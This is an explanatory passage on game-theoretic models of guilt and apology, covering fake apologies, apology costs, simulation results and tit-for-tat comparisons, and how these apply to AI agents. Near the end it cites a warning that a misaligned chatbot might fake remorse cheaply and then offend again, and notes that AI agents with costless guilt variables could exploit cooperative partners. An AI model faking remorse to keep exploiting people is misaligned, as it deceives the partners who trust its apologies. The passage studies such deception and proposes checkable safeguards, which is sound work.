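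Requiring a sacrifice with each apology helps to separate honest agents from cheats. In O'Connor's example in Emotion Researcher, Bob earns one cupcake a day by making cupcakes for Allison, but he steals an extra one. He offers to clean the whole factory to show his remorse. That work isn't worth doing for one more cupcake if he plans to steal again tomorrow, but it is worth doing if he wants to keep his job for years. The same apology is worth more to an honest agent, who gets a long period of cooperation for it, than to a cheat, who gets one more chance to defect.

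If fake apologies always work, a faker gets 3 per round minus whatever it loses by apologising, while two guilt-prone agents get about 2 each. An apology must therefore lower the faker's payoff by more than 1 for the guilt-prone agents to do better. The threshold is the same in the models of social guilt, where γ had to exceed c to keep out unrepentant agents, because an unrepentant agent is in effect a faker that takes the full loss from its apologies.

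The payoff an agent gives up to apologize can be much smaller and still deter faking if partners sometimes detect fake apologies. Suppose a fake works 95% of the time and a partner that detects one never trusts the faker again. In a game averaging 20 rounds, the faker then exploits its partner for about ten rounds and earns about 40.5 in total before deducting what it gives up to apologize. Two guilt-prone agents earn about 40 each, ignoring accidents, so even a very small deduction makes faking the worse choice.

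Rosenstock and O'Connor also measured how likely guilt was to evolve by running 10,000 simulations from different starting populations of unconditional cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone agents and fakers, and recording how often everyone ended up guilt-prone. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt was most likely to evolve at an apology cost of 0.4. When they worked 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When they worked even less often, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it fell on honest agents and was no longer needed to stop fakers. Guilt was always more likely to evolve if apologies cost fakers more than honest agents. This difference in cost might arise if partners demand more from an apology that sounds false.

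Defection remained stable at every setting, so guilt-prone agents could still survive only if there were enough of them at the start. Faking was never stable, because once fakers had displaced the agents that forgave them, plain defectors did better than fakers by not apologising.

Adding grim triggers to the population helped guilt-prone agents when apologizing only slightly reduced an agent's payoff, because grim triggers hurt defectors and fakers more than they hurt the guilt-prone. When apologizing reduced the payoff a lot, grim triggers did so well that guilt became less likely to evolve.

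The models of social guilt include no comparable rival, such as tit-for-tat, which is a serious gap. Over ten rounds of the donation game, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each, while two social reformers with γ = 1.1 and γs = 0.1 earn 7.8 each. Both strategies lose only 1 to a defector. The models show that social guilt can beat defection, but not that a designer should prefer it to simple reciprocity. The case for guilt is stronger where accidents are common, because an apology can end the retaliation that follows them.

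### Guilt that a partner can check

Social guilt protects an agent only if the agent can tell real guilt from pretence. Suppose a program could display guilt without losing any payoff. Against a social reformer with a γ of 1 and a γs of 0.1, it would defect throughout and earn 18, leaving the reformer on −10.1. The reformer does slightly worse than an agent with non-social guilt would, because checking also lowers its payoff.

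People can only partly make this distinction. *Are there non-verbal signals of guilt?* notes that people often say they can detect guilt in others, but that researchers, with some exceptions, had not identified a facial expression for it. O'Connor concludes that guilt is at least somewhat fakeable, unlike emotions with typical expressions, such as fear and anger.

Remorse is easier to fake in software. Rosenstock, who did not take part in the 2025 study, told Science News that for a chatbot today "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". She asked what an AI could verifiably give up, other than money, and warned that a misaligned system might fake remorse and then offend again.

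The guilt variables in the robots and language models described earlier would not meet this requirement. They change an agent's behavior or the text of its prompt, but take nothing from its owner. If owners choose agents by their earnings, an unrepentant agent with such a variable loses nothing through guilt, so its effective γ is zero however large the value in its program. It would exploit social reformers as successfully as the pretender does.

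Partners could inspect the program instead, as in the tournaments where agents read each other's code. They would need to check that the agent reforms after it incurs guilt, since an unrepentant agent also has a guilt variable. But an agent whose code shows that it will cooperate with cooperators doesn't need guilt to earn its partners' trust.

Where inspection is impossible, the agent could pay money when it apologises. A marketplace might hold a deposit for each agent and deduct a fixed amount whenever the agent admits to cheating. Partners could see the deduction, and an amount above c would make repeated cheating and apologising unprofitable. The money could also go to the victim, who gets nothing in these models. Such a payment would work whether or not the agent had any guilt. The main difference from a fine is that the agent chooses whether to pay, so an agent that expects no further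 dealings with its partner could keep the money.
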